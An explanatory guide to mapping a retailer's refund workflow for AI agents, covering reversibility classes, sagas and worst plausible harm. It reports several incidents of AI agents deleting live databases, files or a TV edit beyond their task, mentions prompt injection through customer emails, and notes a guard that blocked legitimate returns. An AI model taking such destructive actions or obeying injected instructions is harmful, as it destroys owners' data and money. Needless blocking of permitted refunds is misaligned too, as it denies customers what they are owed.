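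Accounts of the backups also differ. Crane thought the recent ones were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite. "The agent deleted the database and all its backups" therefore fairly describes what PocketOS could see that weekend, but probably not what Railway still had. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited to learn whether Railway could recover the data. His clients were already working again from the old backup by then.

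A map could have revealed the danger beforehand, but only if it included what the agent was able to do as well as what it was supposed to do:

| Field | Entry based on the task | Entry that shows the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Coding agent, using staging credentials | The agent can also reach a domain token with access to the whole Railway account |
| Data | Reads and writes staging settings | Reads any file on the machine, including one with a token; can delete live volumes |
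| System of record | Not affected, because this is staging | The live database holds the bookings, and its recent backups are on the same volume |

The last column is easier to fill in after an incident than before one. Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete anything. He also complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A mapper who recorded only the token's purpose would have written "domains" and missed its ability to delete data. To discover that, she would have had to search the machine for credentials and find out from Railway what each one permitted. The backup problem was easier to find, since Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

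Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, also made this mistake in July. It treated a live environment as a test one and destroyed the database, and backups saved only part of the data. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they are reason enough to check the credentials whichever model is in use.

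### Four refund steps

The entries below describe an arrangement the retailer might consider. No one has yet examined harm or reversibility. The actor column lists the performer, the credentials, and the person who answers for the step, in that order.

| Step | Actor | Reads | Writes | System of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Classify | Model; its own ticket account; support manager | Subject and text of the email | Reason for return | Mail server for the email, ticket system for the reason |
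| 3. Read the order | Model; its own account, read-only for orders; support manager | Email text, sender's address, order number, item, price, purchase date | Order number on the ticket | Order database |
| 8. Pay | Payment program; a token limited to refunds; finance manager | Approved amount, original payment, earlier refunds | Refund to the original card | Payment provider for the money, ticket system for the approval |
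| 9. Send the reply | Mail program; support mailbox; support manager | Approved text, email address on the order | Message to the customer | Sent-mail archive for the message, order database for the address |

The entry for classifying assumes that the retailer has stopped the "damaged" category from opening a courier claim automatically. Otherwise, the entry would have to list the claim under "writes" and the manager responsible for courier disputes under "actor". The model's account reads the order by looking up the fields directly instead of opening the order page, so the courier receives no query.

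Prompt injection is still a concern in this arrangement, even though no model performs the payment or sends the reply. The payment program uses an amount that a model may have proposed after reading the customer's email, and the mail program sends text that a model may have drafted.

However, the email does not affect where the money or the reply goes. The payment program returns the money to the card that paid for the order, and the mail program uses the address on the order, even if the request came from a different one. An impostor who asks for a refund on someone else's kettle therefore receives neither the $60 nor the reply. These restrictions also inconvenience honest customers who have changed their card or email address since ordering, and staff will have to handle their requests by hand.

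## Whether a step can be undone

Whether a step can be undone depends on the step itself, whether someone has the access and authority to undo it, whether the information that person needs was saved, including a record of how things were before, and the time limit for undoing it. The actor and data fields already contain much of this information, so the mapper can use them to fill in the reversibility field.

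Suppose someone changes the price on an order from $60 to $600 by mistake, and the order database keeps old values for 30 days. On day 5, the database manager can restore the old price. A clerk with read-only access can see the mistake but can't fix it. On day 31, the manager can't restore the price from the database, although the customer's receipt might still show the right figure.

An attempt to undo a step can end in four ways:

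- Restoring: everything returns to how it was, as when a clerk changes the reason for a return back to "changed my mind" before anyone has used it.
- Compensating: a later action makes up for the effect without removing it, as when the retailer refunds $20 too little and then pays the other $20.
- Recovering with difficulty: success depends on someone else, or on an amount of work that nobody can estimate beforehand. PocketOS got its deleted database back, but only because its hosting company had copies that PocketOS couldn't reach.
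- Not recovering: nothing can remove the effect or make up for it, as when a stranger has read a customer's home address.

### Compensation and sagas

Database designers worked on this problem decades before AI agents. They group related changes into a transaction, which a database makes either completely or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions within a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, are ones the system must be able to undo if the transaction fails partway through. Real actions can't be undone, and Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings.

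In Gray's scheme, completing a transaction is a real action, and afterward only another transaction can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, the remedy is a second payment, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. He compares this to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an entry. They mark the error and add a correcting entry, so the books show both. A retailer could treat its tickets the same way, because a clerk who overwrites a model's mistake also removes the evidence of it.

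Gray later told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that if he hands someone a dollar bill, he can only ask for it back, which is another action. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he recalled that researchers had spent more than 25 years trying to build workflows out of transactions nested inside other transactions, without much success. He said most workflow systems had ended up working on the accountants' principle that "you really can't undo the transaction".

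The best-known way of organising compensation is the saga, which was designed for long database transactions that make shorter ones wait for data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting each long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran, so each action needs a matching compensation.

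Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle wants a replacement. The retailer's software reserves a new kettle, books a courier to collect the old one and charges her card for express delivery. To compensate for these steps, the software would release the reservation, cancel the courier and refund the charge. If the card payment fails, the software cancels the courier and then releases the kettle.

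The customer ends up roughly where she started, but other people can see what happens in the meantime. While the kettle is reserved, another shopper might find it out of stock and buy one elsewhere, and releasing it won't bring that sale back. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the courier is already at the door. A saga therefore needs a member of staff to take over when a compensation fails, and the steps that are hardest to compensate are best left until the end.

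### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts the earlier state back | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
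| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

A change is R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. If the retailer's ticket system logs every old value but only administrators can restore them, the same change would be R3 for the model that made it and R1 for an administrator.

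When an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class. An action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An organisation can move some actions into R1 by saving a copy first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the action goes ahead. Saving a copy of a file doesn't help if the action also emails the file to someone.

The classes describe actions that succeed exactly as requested. Some actions won't, so the map needs separate entries for failure paths, such as a payment request that gets no response.

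Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The draft puts 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

Sufi then reviewed a selection of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft on 75, chose a less reversible class for 67 and a more reversible one for six. He is one of the paper's two authors and was the only reviewer, so these figures don't measure the draft's accuracy. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

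Sufi's ratings differed from the draft's mainly in the three middle classes. They agreed on 58 of the 68 tools that the draft had put in R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the middle classes. He kept just one of the 31 tools labelled restorable in R1. Much of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who would have to do the recovery. Two employees filling in a map could well disagree about the same things, so the map should give the person who would do the recovery, the saved information and the time limit as well as the class.

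Copying the hints that come with many MCP tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", is a quick but unreliable way to classify whether a step can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 tools with the classes these hints imply and found 118 differences. The hints also can't express compensation, and the MCP specification warns against relying on them unless their source is trustworthy.

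### When an undo erases someone else's work

Even a successful undo can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi made a mistaken edit to a small text file, sometimes followed it with an edit like one a colleague might make, and then tried three ways of removing the mistake. They repeated each test with four versions of the file.

Restoring a saved copy of the whole file undid the mistake if nobody had edited the file since. If someone had, it erased that person's work every time. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the mistake, so when there was a later edit, it left both the edit and the mistake in place. A third method compared the original, mistaken and current versions. It removed the mistake and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

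In a database trial, a tool created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the new row and returned the database to exactly its starting state. Comparing only the starting and final states would have made this look like a perfect recovery.

The trials with Git, a program that developers use to save versions of their code, went wrong differently. Each saved version is called a commit, and the documented way to undo one is to step back to the version before it. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's commit from the current version instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk. In another trial, the undo command lost Git's record that two sets of changes were being merged.

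The same thing could happen at the retailer. Suppose a model enters the wrong reason for a return at 10 a.m., and at 11 a.m. a clerk adds a note to the ticket about a phone call. Restoring the whole ticket to its 9:59 version would delete her note. It would be safer to restore only the "reason" field, and only if it still contains the model's entry. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar rule in the database. It undid the change when someone had since edited a different row, and left the data alone when someone had since edited the same row.

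Whether an undo works can depend on the software a clerk is using. In one set of browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting. So closing a tab might lose one clerk's half-written reply but not another's.

These are all small tests that the researchers chose to probe particular claims. They show that such failures happen, but not how often.

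### Replaying recorded agent runs

Waghmare and Sufi also examined whether a permission rule based on their classes would have stopped attacks. They used 2,158 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The researchers counted how often each rule would have paused the recorded actions to ask a person, without running the agents again.

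A simple read/write rule required asking before any action that changes something. The alternative, the session guard, used the five classes and also tracked what the agent had read. Once the agent had read any data, the guard assigned R4 to every action that could send data out, unless all the destinations were on an approved list.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The session guard would have paused all 29 actions, while the read/write rule would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times.

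All 11 extra catches depend on the guard counting a web visit as a possible leak, which it does because an agent can hide stolen data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler rule. The replay is therefore decent evidence for tracking where data can go, but little evidence for the five classes themselves.

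For a retailer, the number of requests for approval is probably the more useful result. In the benchmark's retail tasks, both rules would have triggered 776 of them in 456 runs, or about 1.7 per run. At that rate, 400 customer requests a day would lead to about 680 requests for approval, though the benchmark covers more than refunds. A replay also can't show whether a person would have approved or refused, or what the agent would have done next. Waghmare and Sufi haven't tested the guard in a live deployment, and they don't claim that it reduces harm.

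### Scoring a whole sequence

Agents usually take several actions to finish a task, so an organisation may want to judge how reversible the whole sequence is. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a sequence the score of its least reversible step. The program it describes, also called POLAR, searches for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if it can't find one with a score of at least 0.80.

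A person writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed, and the scores come from these notes. If another tool exactly undoes the action, the step's score is *w*, a number up to 1 that reflects the person's confidence. If the action is reversible only under some condition, the score is *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If another tool can only compensate for the action, the score is *w* × (1 − *L*), where *L* represents the loss, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or reaches the outside world, for instance by sending a message, scores 0.

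With invented weights, the replacement kettle might score like this if the retailer also emails the customer:

| Step | Way back | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a kettle | Release it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Book a courier | Cancel and pay a fee | 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) | 0.855 |
| Email the customer | None | – | 0 |

The lowest score is 0, so POLAR would block the sequence. Averaging the scores would give 0.62, which would make the plan look partly reversible even though nobody can recall the email. Without the email, the lowest score would be 0.855 and the plan could go ahead.

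Taking the minimum doesn't account for how losses add up. Ten courier bookings would score 0.855, the same as one, although cancelling them would cost ten fees. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed the threshold.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains: airline, retail and telecom. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The average task reward, which reflects whether the agent did what the task required, rose with POLAR in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two strongest did worse.

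Retail rewards fell for five of the six models. The reward for gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. Among only the runs that finished without technical errors both with and without POLAR, retail rewards fell for four models and stayed the same for two.

One possible reason is that POLAR blocked actions that customers legitimately ask for. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them, giving them a score of 0 because it treated them as effects on the outside world. If a retailer blocked every irreversible step, it could not pay refunds.

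Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one variation, POLAR accepted only exact inverses, and the airline tools have none, so it refused almost every change. One model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a separate set of runs. General caution might explain the improvement just as well. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

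A low score seems more useful as a reason to ask someone than as a reason to refuse. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

### Other ways to classify actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, assign each tool to one of four classes before the agent starts: idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. Their program handles changes a user makes to the instructions halfway through a task. It looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that it can't exactly reverse. It keeps the work before that action, compensates where it can, and makes a new plan.

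In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, this method's results scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as the 3.17 for restarting. It threw away an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting. The tests used simulated tools, so no bookings were cancelled with real hotels.

Classifying tools beforehand suits a workflow map because the retailer can then move irreversible steps later or look for tools that are easier to reverse. Zhai and colleagues note that better planning by the agent can't remove the consequences of an action it has already taken. But a single label per tool is crude. They also calculate the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, which doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. If an agent has nine lookup tools and one payment tool, the share is 90%, even if almost all its actions are payments.

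On a workflow map, "no effect" is a clearer label than "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Zhai and colleagues call these actions idempotent, but programmers normally use the word for actions that have the same effect whether they happen once or several times. Setting a ticket to "closed" is idempotent in this usual sense, even though it changes the ticket.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that controls ordinary applications through the screen and shows the class of each action to the person supervising the agent. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it can restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. In automated tests, it restored the protected information in 4 of 6 trials. Two comparison agents restored it in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5 trials, but they had no restore command, so the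 comparison was rather one-sided.

These schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and Yang and colleagues treat an erroneous notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, and POLAR gives it a score of 0. A correction can change what a customer expects, but it can't make her forget what she read. The map can record both facts by listing the email as R4 and noting what the correction should contain.

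### Three hard cases

A clerk answers a complaint on the retailer's public page and accidentally pastes in the customer's home address. She deletes the message four minutes later. The page looks as it did before, but she can't find out who read the address or took a screenshot. Posting the reply is therefore R4, even though the page has a delete button. Deleting the message still helps because it stops more people from reading it. The retailer should keep a private copy, since it may have to tell the customer exactly what other people could see.

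The second case is a refund that the retailer wants back. Suppose it refunds $600 for the $60 kettle and asks the customer to return $540. Recovering the money depends on her cooperation, as it does with the person holding Gray's dollar bill. She may have spent it, and pursuing her could cost more than $540. Overpaying is therefore R3 at best. Underpaying is only R2, because the retailer can send the missing amount without her help. The class of the payment step depends on the direction of the error, and the map should show the worse class.

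Whether a step can be undone can also depend on timing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of agent action and treats moving funds as irreversible. A trade that someone can cancel within a fixed window is partially reversible. If the retailer's payment provider has a similar window for refunds, an overpayment is easy to fix until it closes.

Finally, changing a label inside the company can have a legal effect that changing it back may not undo. Suppose a law gives the retailer 14 days to answer a formal complaint, starting when it records one, and a model labels an ordinary grumble "formal complaint". A clerk can change the label back with one click, but the deadline may keep running. It is worse if the model removes the label from a real complaint, because a clerk who restores it on day 12 has only two days left to answer.

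*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies writing to a ticket as reversible and a regulatory filing as irreversible "with legal effect". This label is an entry on a ticket, but its consequences are closer to those of a filing, so the mapper should classify it by its consequences and give it a separate line from the ordinary categories. She should also ask a lawyer which event starts the deadline, because it might be the arrival of the email rather than the label.

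### The ten refund steps

The entries below rely on invented details about two systems. The ticket system keeps old values for 90 days, and support staff can restore them. The payment program issues a payment as soon as a supervisor approves it.

| Step | Who can undo it, and how | Until when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Store the message | Support staff delete the ticket | Someone adds to it | R1 |
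| 2. Classify it | Support staff restore the old reason | Approval | R1 |
| 3. Read the order | Nothing to undo for the lookup; staff correct the order number on the ticket | Approval | R0 for the lookup, R1 for the number |
| 4. Decide eligibility | Support staff change the entry | Approval | R1 |
| 5. Set the amount | Support staff change the entry | Approval | R1 |
| 6. Draft the reply | Support staff restore an earlier version | Sending | R1 |
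| 7. Approve | Nobody can withdraw it in time | No time at all | R3 |
| 8. Pay | Finance pays a shortfall, or asks the customer to return an excess | Depends on the customer | R3 |
| 9. Send the reply | Nobody; staff can send a correction | No time at all | R4 |
| 10. Close the ticket | Support staff reopen it | 90 days | R1 |

The classification of steps 1 and 10 is debatable because each automatically sends the customer an acknowledgement or a survey. The table follows Waghmare and Sufi's convention of classifying each step by its main change and ignoring incidental notifications, though they acknowledge that a stricter reviewer might choose a higher class. The table also treats the company that runs the model as part of the retailer's operation, although the retailer can't take back an email that company has already processed.

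Approval is R3 only because it releases the payment. If the payment program waited 30 minutes, a supervisor who spotted a wrong amount could withdraw her approval before any money moved. Approval would then be R1 for those 30 minutes, though the refund would be slightly slower. The delay has to cover every way of starting a payment. Railway had a delay on deletions, but it didn't apply to the request PocketOS's agent sent.

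A time limit helps only if someone notices the mistake before it expires. The retailer's staff need two days to notice a systematic error, and about 800 requests arrive in that time. A half-hour delay could be long enough to catch a supervisor's misclick, but it is too short to catch a model that adds the delivery charge to every refund.

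## The worst harm a step could plausibly do

The maximum plausible harm of a step is the worst outcome it could cause under failures one can reasonably expect. The reversibility classes don't measure this. Overpayments of $2 and $1,000 to a customer are both hard to recover, but only the $1,000 overpayment matters much to the retailer.

A decision changes nothing by itself, so its entry should give the harm that would follow if the decision were wrong and no later step caught it. For the eligibility decision, that is the harm of a wrong payment or a wrong refusal.

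Three other measures are easy to confuse with maximum plausible harm. Suppose a model wrongly adds a $5 delivery charge to eight refunds a day. Suppose also that once every four years, a fault makes it grant every request until staff notice two days later. With these invented figures, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Meaning | In the refund process |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error | The most common mistake | $5 |
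| Expected loss | The average loss, weighted by likelihood | About $73 a day |
| Maximum plausible harm | The worst result of failures one can reasonably expect | $48,000 |
| Worst conceivable outcome | The worst result anyone can imagine | $960,000 or more |

The expected loss is $40 a day in delivery charges plus about $33 a day for the rare fault ($48,000 spread over 1,460 days). That total is the right figure for a budget, but the rare fault would cost the retailer nothing for years and then up to $48,000 in two days, which could be a serious problem for a small company.

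The total would reach $960,000 only if all 800 customers in those two days had placed a $1,200 order, the largest on the retailer's books. That is conceivable but not plausible when the average refund is $60. Almost any step looks ruinous if the mapper allows coincidences like this, so the worst conceivable outcome doesn't help the mapper decide which steps need more protection.

### What counts as plausible

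The mapper should consider at least four kinds of failure. An input may be wrong, such as when a customer types someone else's order number. A fault may repeat, because software that gets one case wrong may get every similar case wrong. A message may be hostile, such as an email with hidden instructions for the model. A safeguard may fail at the same time as the step it protects.

Software can repeat a fault quickly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a copy of a project. The agent wrote a clean-up script that protected linked folders only at the top level, and the script deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence about this incident. Still, a person deleting folders by hand would have had much more time to notice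 the mistake.

Hostile messages can also make past averages misleading. If a customer finds wording that always gets a refund and posts it on a forum, the people who copy it will probably choose their most expensive orders.

The mapper will find it harder to decide how many safeguards to assume have failed. Assuming that none have will make the estimate too low, while assuming that all have will make every step look disastrous. Property insurers have dealt with this question for decades.

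### How insurers estimate a large loss

Arundel (2025), in *Why is Mining like Insurance?*, describes three loss estimates that an insurer makes for a mine. The normal loss estimate is the largest loss from a single event when all protection works and the fire department responds as planned. The probable maximum loss assumes that one major active protection system, such as the sprinklers, is out of action. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that all protection is impaired and no fire department comes.

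Other insurers define their loss estimates differently. *The great confusion in loss estimation* (Sølvsten and Herwig, 2022) compares nine common definitions by whether each assumes that fire protection systems, firefighting and the separation between buildings limit the damage. One of the nine, the estimated maximum loss, assumes that alarms and sprinklers fail, help arrives late and magnetic fire doors stay open, but it normally assumes that a fully sealed fire wall holds.

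Some of the retailer's safeguards depend on noticing a mistake, as when a supervisor checks payments. A spending limit enforced by the payment provider works whether or not anyone notices. A reasonable rule is to assume that safeguards of the first kind fail, and to count the second kind only if someone has tested them and the model can't change them.

*How does the Insurance Industry use the Principles of Management* (Grammatika, 2019) explains that if no engineer has inspected a site, an insurer may take the maximum foreseeable loss to be everything insurable there, plus the related loss of income. Someone mapping a workflow can be just as cautious when estimating the worst harm a step could do, and ignore any limit that nobody has tested.

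The insurance terms are not well standardised. McGuinness (1969), in *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?*, collected definitions from more than a hundred underwriters and executives over four years and found that no two fully agreed. He thought the definitions lacked a stated probability. He defined the probable maximum loss as the share of a property's value that losses will not exceed in a stated proportion of cases. If that share is 40% for a $1 million warehouse at a proportion of 99%, then 99 out of 100 fires will cost $400,000 or less.

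Maximum plausible harm does not include such a probability, because few companies have recorded enough AI failures to calculate one. It is closer to Allianz's maximum foreseeable loss, which, as Grammatika explains, measures how large a loss could be, not how likely it is.

### Severity, and why multiplying scores is a mistake

In a related method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, work out the effects and rate their severity. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines severity by the worst potential consequence of a failure, in terms of injury, property damage or damage to the system. Its four categories are catastrophic, critical, marginal and minor. The standard excludes software, so a mapper who uses these categories for an AI model is only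 borrowing the idea.

In a version popular in the car industry, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and work on the failures with the highest numbers first.

Multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can give a rare disaster the same score as a common nuisance. Quality Digest (2020) describes two failures that both score 240. One is rated 10, 8 and 3. The factory catches nearly all the faulty parts, but one that gets through can kill a customer. The other is rated 3, 8 and 10, and the worst it can do is annoy someone.

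The refund process could produce an even worse ranking. Suppose the retailer rates revealing a customer's address to a stalker as 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 8 for detection, for a product of 80. Wrongly refunding a delivery charge might get 2, 8 and 6, for a product of 96, so the retailer would address the mistaken refunds first.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) argues against multiplying severity, occurrence and detection ratings into a single score. Each rating only gives an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rating produces a meaningless number. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, so very different failures often tie. Wheeler suggests sorting by severity first, then by occurrence, and then by detection. However, a very unlikely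 failure with a severity of 8 will then always rank above a common one with a severity of 7.

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplied score with a table of priorities. According to Quality Digest, the table gives the most weight to severity. But a failure that could kill someone still gets a low priority if the design makes it physically impossible. This suggests that in workflows, too, it is better to make the worst outcome impossible where the retailer can, rather than just unlikely.

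### Calculating the harm of the refund step

For harms that money can measure, a simple estimate is:

harm per case × cases affected before detection, up to any cap

The retailer's payment program rejects any refund larger than the original payment, so a single wrong refund can cost at most $1,200. A repeated fault will affect cheap and expensive orders alike, so the average refund, $60, is more useful than the maximum for estimating its harm. If a fault grants all 800 requests that arrive in the two days before staff notice, the harm is 800 × $60 = $48,000.

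Suppose the retailer lets refunds go out without a supervisor's approval, but only up to a total of $5,000 a day. Over two days, the same fault could cost the retailer at most $10,000. Once refunds reach the cap, the remaining requests should go to staff. If the software refused them instead, customers who were owed refunds would lose money.

The worst case also depends on how the cap resets. If it resets at midnight and the fault starts at noon on Monday, the two days run until noon on Wednesday and touch three calendar days, so the fault could cause $15,000 in payments. A cap on any rolling 24-hour period would keep the total at $10,000.

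The $48,000 estimate is too high in one respect, because many of those customers would have been entitled to their refunds. If 70% were, the retailer would wrongly pay out only about $14,400. But the estimate leaves out the cost of correcting the mistakes. If staff spend 15 minutes reviewing each of the 800 cases, that adds 200 hours of work. Such indirect costs can be larger than the direct ones. Arundel reports that business interruption accounts for 70% of the claim costs in his company's collection of mining losses.

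The detection time deserves the most scrutiny. Staff might notice within two days that every request is succeeding, but an extra $5 on each refund is much less obvious, and few customers will complain about it. If the retailer grants 70% of requests, it pays 280 refunds a day. If nobody noticed the fault for 90 days, it would affect 25,200 refunds and cost $126,000, which is far worse than two days of granting every request. Before relying on the two-day figure, the retailer needs a check that finds small errors quickly, such as an ordinary program that compares each refund with the policy every day.

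### Harms that money doesn't measure

Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and has her online orders delivered to her new home, but they still share an account with the retailer. He emails about a broken kettle, and the model drafts a helpful reply that includes the address where the courier will collect it. The retailer sends the reply to the email account listed on the order, which he can access, and he learns where she lives.

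The mapper should describe the harm in words, such as "reveals a home address to someone dangerous", and put it in the highest severity category. Multiplying harm per case by the number of cases doesn't work here, because the retailer could send the same sentence to 799 other customers without hurting anyone, and an average over all 800 would make the danger look tiny. Converting the harm to dollars would invite someone to offset it against the savings from automation.

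Withholding the address from the model can still serve as the equivalent of a cap, because the model can't put an address it never received in a reply. An ordinary program can also reject any draft that contains a street address, but this is less reliable because people can write an address in many ways.

### Granting and refusing do different harm

A single decision can lead to very different harms depending on which way it goes. If the retailer wrongly refunds a kettle, it loses $60, but if it wrongly refuses, the customer loses $60 and may be much less able to afford it. The retailer can find its own losses in its accounts, but it may never hear from a customer who gives up after a refusal. Wrong refusals could therefore continue much longer than two days, and a spending cap would not limit them.

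The map should have separate harm entries for "grant" and "refuse", because granting a request is sometimes more harmful than refusing it. Wrongly refusing someone access to a customer's account is an inconvenience, but wrongly granting it could expose everything the customer has bought.

In health insurance, a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, and some US states have laws that treat the two outcomes differently. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to make that judgement. Texas's Senate Bill 815, also from 2025, bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. California's September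 2026 law on firing decisions addresses a similar danger, that an employer might leave a dismissal to AI alone.

None of these laws covers a kettle refund. Where such a law does apply, it overrides the mapper's estimate, and the "refuse" or "dismiss" line must have a qualified person as its actor, even if the model is very accurate. A ban on decisions made by AI alone may still let a model recommend a refusal, but a ban worded like the one in Texas leaves much less room for that.

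### A television series and a failed backup

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an incident reported in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, which produces the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge*, gave an AI agent access to its server, and the agent deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed, though the raw footage survived. Aftonbladet estimated that several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

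It isn't clear that an AI agent was responsible. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the programme director of the broadcaster TV4 denied that an AI agent had acted independently and called the failed backup the main problem. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI", but it has kept the details private. The dispute matters less for the harm estimate, because any person or program with permission to delete the edit could have caused the same loss.

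One could argue that the backup failure was too unlikely a coincidence for a mapper to treat as plausible. If a disastrous deletion happens in one year out of 100 and the backup is broken 1% of the time, the two should coincide about once in 10,000 years.

But that calculation assumes someone repairs a broken backup promptly. Nobody needs a backup on an ordinary day, so it can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. The Department of Defense standard calls a failure undetectable if operators cannot find out about it, and the failure of a backup that nobody tests comes close to this. The calculation also assumes that the deletion and the backup failure are independent. At PocketOS, the deletion removed the recent backups stored on the same volume, and the script that deleted 48,218 files also damaged the project's version history.

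So the backup failure should have counted as plausible unless someone had recently restored files from the backup and the agent couldn't delete it. The reports don't mention whether Mastiff had tested restoring files. If it hadn't, the harm entry for "delete a file" should have been the loss of the whole edit. The mapper should also have asked whether the agent could reach the raw footage, because losing that would have meant filming the series again.

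A working backup can greatly reduce the harm from a deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, but he recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service. The mistake still mattered, but the harm was probably closer to a spoiled afternoon than to the loss of hundreds of days of work.

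### Are these estimates just guesses?

These estimates are to some extent subjective. Sølvsten and Herwig concede that even insurers' estimates are partly subjective and depend on the experience of the person making them. McGuinness would probably object to the method used here, since he wanted probabilities based on facts and not "pulled from the air".

However, the retailer can often make a good decision with a rough range. Suppose the mapper thinks a fault could affect 600 to 1,000 requests, at an average of $50 to $75 each. The harm is then between $30,000 and $75,000. If the retailer can't afford to lose $20,000, it doesn't need a better estimate to know that the step needs a limit. With a rolling cap of $5,000 a day and a two-day detection time, the most it can lose is $10,000 at either end of the range. The retailer also doesn't have to know how often the fault will happen.

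This reply works less well for deciding how much to spend on protection, because that decision does need a probability. A $100,000 safeguard against a $48,000 loss might be worthwhile if the fault happens every year, but not if it happens once a century. The list of plausible failures is also a matter of judgement, and a cap won't help with a failure that nobody thought of.

The estimates can improve. McGuinness suggested comparing each underwriter's estimates with the actual losses, so that underwriters could learn which of their estimates were poor. The retailer could do the same after every incident. It could also measure its detection time by putting a harmless error into a test copy of its daily reports and seeing how long staff take to notice it.

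### The ten refund steps

These entries assume a rolling cap of $5,000 a day on unapproved refunds and a detection time of two days.

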